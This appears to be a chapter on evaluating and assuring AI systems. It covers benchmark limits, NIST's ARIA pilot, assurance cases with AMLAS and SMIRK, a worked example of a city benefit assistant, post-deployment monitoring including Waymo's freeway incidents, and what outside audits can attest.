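A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. If one model gets 97% of 200 questions right and another gets 99%, they have made six mistakes and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if those are their true rates, the weaker model makes three times as many mistakes, which would matter a great deal in use. Errors in the answer key make the comparison even less reliable, since the few answers marked wrong may be correct. A saturated test is still useful for detecting when a new version of a model has become worse.

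The wording and layout of a test can change a score substantially. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports that the score of Yi-6B, a small model from an earlier generation, fell from about 61% to 48% on a widely used multiple-choice test when researchers replaced the labels A, B, C and D with other symbols. The questions and answers stayed the same. A company that uses such a model with its own layout could get results quite different from the published ones.

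Test conditions and graders can shift a result in either direction, as a pilot of NIST's ARIA programme shows. NIST (2025) tested three applications: a trip planner, a meal planner, and one that discusses television series without spoilers. It tested each with a short list of fixed prompts, people who tried to make it fail, and people who used it for an ordinary task. Annotators assessed the conversations, and the ordinary users also filled in a questionnaire. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

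| Application | Fixed prompts, annotators | Deliberate attacks, annotators | Ordinary use, annotators | Ordinary use, the users themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The applications had different tasks, so it makes sense to compare scores only within a row, and even there the scores did not all come from the same questions. Testing with only the fixed prompts would have overestimated the trip planner's performance in ordinary use and underestimated the meal planner's. There were few fixed prompts, and a few unusual ones can dominate the results of such a short test. For example, one of the eight for the meal planner asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

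The users considered the television guide riskier than the annotators did, and the other two applications less risky. Both views are useful, because users know whether they got what they wanted, while an annotator is more likely to notice that a recipe contains an ingredient the user can't eat. The annotators chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 answers about whether an application had broken one of its rules.

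### Results that do not carry over

Even a well-run trial with real users may not predict results elsewhere. For example, three schools might each run a randomised trial of an AI tutor for mathematics and compare exam scores out of 100.

At the first school, a teacher leads every session, and students with the tutor score 8 points higher on average than those without it. The stronger half of the class gains 14 points and the weaker half only 2, so a school that wants to help students who are falling behind might be disappointed even if it gets the same average gain.

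The second school gives students a login and lets them decide when to use the tutor. Few use it, and the average rises by 1 point. This trial is good evidence about what happens when a school makes a tutor available, but weak evidence about how the tutor would affect a student who used it every day.

At the third school, students use the tutor for homework, and their exam scores fall by 5 points. Some of them may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from doing themselves, but the fall in scores alone doesn't establish the cause.

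All three results could be correct, but averaging them would be a mistake because the average, a gain of about 1.3 points, would not show the large gain at the first school or the loss at the third. A fourth school that hopes for 8 points should ask whether its teachers will lead the sessions. If it plans only to give students a login, the second school is the closer comparison, and an easy first test would be to count how many students open the tutor in the first month.

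## Deciding on the evidence and keeping it current

An evaluator may end up with a proof about one small program, thousands of graded conversations and a list of successful attacks, which can't be combined into a single score. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation bring different kinds of evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. If the argument is about safety, they usually call it a safety case.

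### How an assurance case joins the evidence

Suppose the city has tested its invented housing-benefit assistant on 8,200 English conversations about eligibility. That is slightly more than the 7,750 in the longer test, because the automatic grader misses 5% of the errors. The council decided beforehand to accept up to three confirmed errors, and its officers confirmed two. One part of its assurance case might look like this:

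| Part | The city's text |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 1,000 English conversations about eligibility contains a wrong statement about it. |
| Evidence | Officers confirmed two errors in 8,200 test conversations. |
| Argument | An assistant that just missed the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing so few. |
| Assumptions | Residents will type much the same questions as people ask on the telephone line. The grader catches 95% of errors. |
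| Doubt | Residents may leave out more details when they type. |

The council accepts an assumption without proving it, so it has to state the assumption where a reader can object. A doubt is a reason the claim might be false. The council can answer this doubt with its pilot, or leave it open and explain why it accepts the risk.

Writing down the argument can show that a piece of evidence supports no useful claim. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan criticize local robustness proofs on these grounds. Such a proof covers only tiny changes to one input, and nobody can list all the inputs a car will meet, so they find it unclear what the proof contributes to a case for the car's safety.

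Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that the argument holds only in the context it describes. The city's case, for example, does not cover conversations in Polish.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a learned component as engineers develop the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, each with an argument template that engineers fill in for their own system. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector that helps a car obey stop signs.

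1. Scope: the engineers start from the dangers of the whole car. A missed sign could send it into a junction, and an imaginary one could cause a rear-end collision. They decide that the detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames.
2. Requirements: they translate this into a measure that suits the model. The example uses a single score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The score must reach 0.90, even in rain, fog or glare.
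3. Data: they check that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The example's images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic images to make up for a lack of heavy rain.
4. Training: they log their decisions and choose among the models that meet the requirements by weighing missed signs against false alarms.
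5. Verification: people who did not develop the model test it on data the developers have not used, with extra difficult cases. They can add proofs, but must justify why the formula represents the requirement.
6. Deployment: the engineers repeat tests on the car's own computer, which may store the weights less precisely, and plan how to monitor the detector in use.

The translation in the second stage is easy to get wrong. A model with very few false alarms could reach 0.90 while missing too many signs, so the engineers have to show that any model that reaches 0.90 also meets all three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise measures as one of the method's open questions.

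The engineers may also have to return to an earlier stage after deployment. One team applied AMLAS to software that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. In use, the software could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this danger, so the team had to revise its original analysis.

AMLAS covers one component, so a car also needs a safety case for the whole vehicle. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, not for language models. The city could follow its steps in the same order, but would have to write much of the argument itself.

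### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK's developers published a complete AMLAS case for their simulated braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for something harmless. The limit on false detections is very strict because the driver can do almost nothing about unnecessary braking, but can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian.

The pedestrian detector could not meet that limit alone, so the developers added a guard, a second network trained to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds part of a new image badly, that part probably shows something unlike those images, and SMIRK does not brake for it.

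Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on 208,884 images. The pedestrians were a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
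| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The developers concluded that the system with the guard met every requirement. But in the last row, the results use a limit of 3% for sequences with two or more misses, while the written requirement allows only 1%. The system's rate was 2.3%, so it does not meet the requirement as written.

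The published counts show a more serious problem with the guard, which caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres show the worker. SMIRK missed roughly 9% of those, more than the 7% it is allowed to miss overall. The guard probably rejected the worker as unlike the training data, which contained only people in ordinary or business clothes. Once the guard rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object, so one mistake could stop the car from braking for a person.

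This problem was not apparent on the developers' own test images, where the guard raised the number of misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK started braking immediately in all of them, including four with the worker, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car barely slowed. Both scenarios counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. Slightly altered repeats of the scenarios also passed, but too few included the worker to rule out a problem with the guard.

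The developers acknowledge other limits. The case covers one upright pedestrian on an empty rural road in clear daylight. The simulated scenes contain only what the scripts put there, so they include few things that could cause a false detection. With the guard, SMIRK missed about 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The companies involved were also so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had done what.

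Other teams have since applied AMLAS to different systems. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page lists a satellite system that detects wildfires and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS's six stages to systems that learn from rewards. SMIRK's code, data and safety case remain useful because outsiders can use them to check the numbers.

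### Arguing towards a conclusion already chosen

A team usually writes an assurance case because it wants permission to use the system, which gives it a reason to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

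The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe instead of collecting reasons it is safe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on assurance methods, recommend recording specific doubts about each step and investigating them. It also helps to preregister the thresholds and to give the final judgement to people who don't depend on the launch.

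None of this works if recording doubts becomes a formality. A useful entry for SMIRK would have been "the guard may reject people in work clothes", along with the number of rejections that would make the team change the guard. The city could pay a benefit officer to write the strongest case against launching its assistant, and publish it next to the case in favour.

### When the evidence falls short

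The city can respond to weak evidence by narrowing the intended use, adding a guard or human review, gathering more evidence, or not deploying the assistant. Suppose its tests produced these invented results:

| | English | Polish | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors in 8,200 conversations (at most 3) | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Share of errors the grader catches | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Usable answers to eligibility questions (at least 95%) | 97% | 96% | 91% |

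The Bengali version fails on both errors and usable answers, so the council should not deploy it. Human review could catch some errors, but it would not help the residents who get no usable answer. If the supplier improves the assistant, the council needs to run a fresh test and count it as another attempt.

The Polish version seems to pass, but its grader misses 30% of errors, so an assistant exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would have an 18% chance of passing instead of the 5% the council intended. The council needs more evidence, which it can get by having officers read all 8,200 Polish conversations. This would take about 680 hours at five minutes each. The extra reading does not give the supplier a second chance, because the conversations and the limit stay the same and the officers can only find more errors.

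The English version passes, but volunteers in the invented user study did worse with the assistant when judging whether households with a student qualified. They were right 60% of the time with it and 75% without it. Overall, they were right 88% of the time with it and 80% without it. The assistant's replies about students were correct, but they listed so many exceptions that people misunderstood them.

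The council can exclude those households from the intended use. Before the conversation starts, a short program asks whether anyone in the household is a student, and gives those who answer yes an adviser's phone number. The council should announce this restriction clearly.

A wrong "no" is still the error the city is least likely to hear about. For the first three months, an officer could therefore check every reply that tells a resident they don't qualify before the resident sees it. At 10,000 such replies a year, that is about 40 per working day. The council should include some deliberate errors to find out whether the officers are still reading carefully.

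On this evidence, the council should open the assistant in English to households without students, with those checks, and keep the Polish and Bengali versions closed. Waiting for all three languages would deny English speakers a service that helped the volunteers, while opening all three now would expose Bengali speakers to a known failure. The council should move some of the adviser time it saves to the Polish and Bengali telephone lines, so that those residents benefit too.

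It should also decide now what would make it close the assistant again. If the assistant got 1 in 1,000 replies wrong, officers who checked 2,500 replies over three months would expect to find two or three errors. They would find six or more only about 4% of the time, so six errors is a reasonable threshold for closing it.

### What ends the life of a result

The council's decision applies to the assistant it tested. Several kinds of change can make the result out of date:

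| Change | Example | What the city should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces or compresses the model. | All the tests |
| New instructions | Replies must now stay under 80 words. | The eligibility test and user study, since short replies may omit exceptions |
| New tool | The assistant can read application records. | Tests of complete tasks, access and privacy |
| New users | Landlords start asking about their tenants. | Tests with questions from landlords |
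| New conditions | The benefit rules change in April. | The expected answers and every test that uses them |

Zheng and colleagues recommend updating the written conditions and promises for each learned component along with the model, its data and its operating conditions. This would help the city see which parts of its assurance case a change affects. For example, a new opening time on the website affects almost none of the case, while a new model affects nearly every result.

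Some changes come from the supplier, so the city's contract should require it to announce new versions and keep the old one available during testing. As a precaution, the city could run 300 varied questions every night. If the system got 1 in 100 questions wrong, this test would have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. It would usually miss a rise in the error rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500.

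Regulators also review systems again when conditions change. Waymo updated its passenger safety plan when it expanded its service area and added a new vehicle. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) reports that California's Public Utilities Commission approved the updated plan in August 2026.

### Watching the system in use

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They distinguish six kinds of monitoring, which the city could use as follows:

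- Functionality: do the answers still follow the benefit rules?
- Operations: does the service respond on the day rents go up?
- Human factors: do residents understand the replies?
- Security: can someone make the assistant reveal another resident's details?
- Compliance: does the city delete conversations when the law requires it?
- Large-scale impacts: do more eligible families claim, and do some groups benefit less than others?

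Monitoring a system is hard even when a team knows what to monitor. Rao and colleagues found a lack of trusted standards and of staff with the right skills. The correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. Records may be spread across several organisations, and collecting more of them can intrude on users' privacy. People often ignore pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. The workshop participants also did not agree on who should monitor a system or how often to re-evaluate it.

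Using a system can expose gaps in the evidence for it, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars. In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that a company committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones and a recall of 4,000 cars. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that Waymo paused freeway rides in May while it updated its software.

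Fortune reported in November 2026 that, after freeway rides resumed, several cars had again entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused the rides nationwide. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The cause may have been different from April's, but the software update had not solved the problem of freeway closures.

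In May, Waymo had pointed out that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026). That number doesn't show how well they handle a closed freeway. If the cars had met only 100 such closures, 13 failures would be a 13% failure rate, however many construction zones they passed safely on city streets. Waymo's low injury rate doesn't show this either, because its mileage analysis left out freeways. Narrowing the service to city streets was sensible, because the company has the most evidence there.

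### What an outside auditor can attest

One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when so many fail to comply. An outside audit can help, but its findings depend on what the auditor examined.

| The auditor's finding | What the auditor examines | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier followed its own procedure. | Records and interviews | The procedure may be weak. |
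| The supplier reported its results accurately. | The original test data | The test may measure the wrong thing. |
| The test supports the claim. | The questions, sampling and grading | The supplier may have misreported the results. |
| The assistant met the threshold in a new test. | The version in service | The next version may behave differently. |

Suppose a developer's published safety framework requires a test for dangerous abilities before every release, and allows the release if a senior manager accepts the result. An auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and the manager accepted the result. The developer has complied with its framework, even if the test found a dangerous ability. To learn whether the model is safe to release, someone has to examine the test results and the safeguards.

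This difference matters for the new audits in the United States. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had told the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Internal controls are a company's own rules and checks, such as who may approve a release. An auditor who finds them sound has learned how the company makes decisions, which is useful, but has not tested what its models do.

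Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). If an auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a careless developer with a weak framework could pass while a cautious developer fails for breaking a strict commitment. Readers of these audit reports should therefore check the framework as well as the verdict. They should also find out who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor could run new tests.

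### Questions to ask about someone else's evaluation

- What decision is the evaluation meant to support, and would the claim justify that decision if it were true?
- Which version did the evaluators test, with which instructions and tools, and is it the version people will use?
- Where did the test cases come from, and which users or conditions do they leave out?
- How did the system do for the group or condition with the worst results?
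- Who set the passing score, and had they already seen any results?
- How many earlier attempts did the supplier make?
- Who graded the outputs, and how many deliberately planted errors did they catch?
- What is the strongest reason to think the conclusion is wrong, and what did the evaluators do about it?
- Who will notice if the system starts to fail, and do they have the authority to switch it off?
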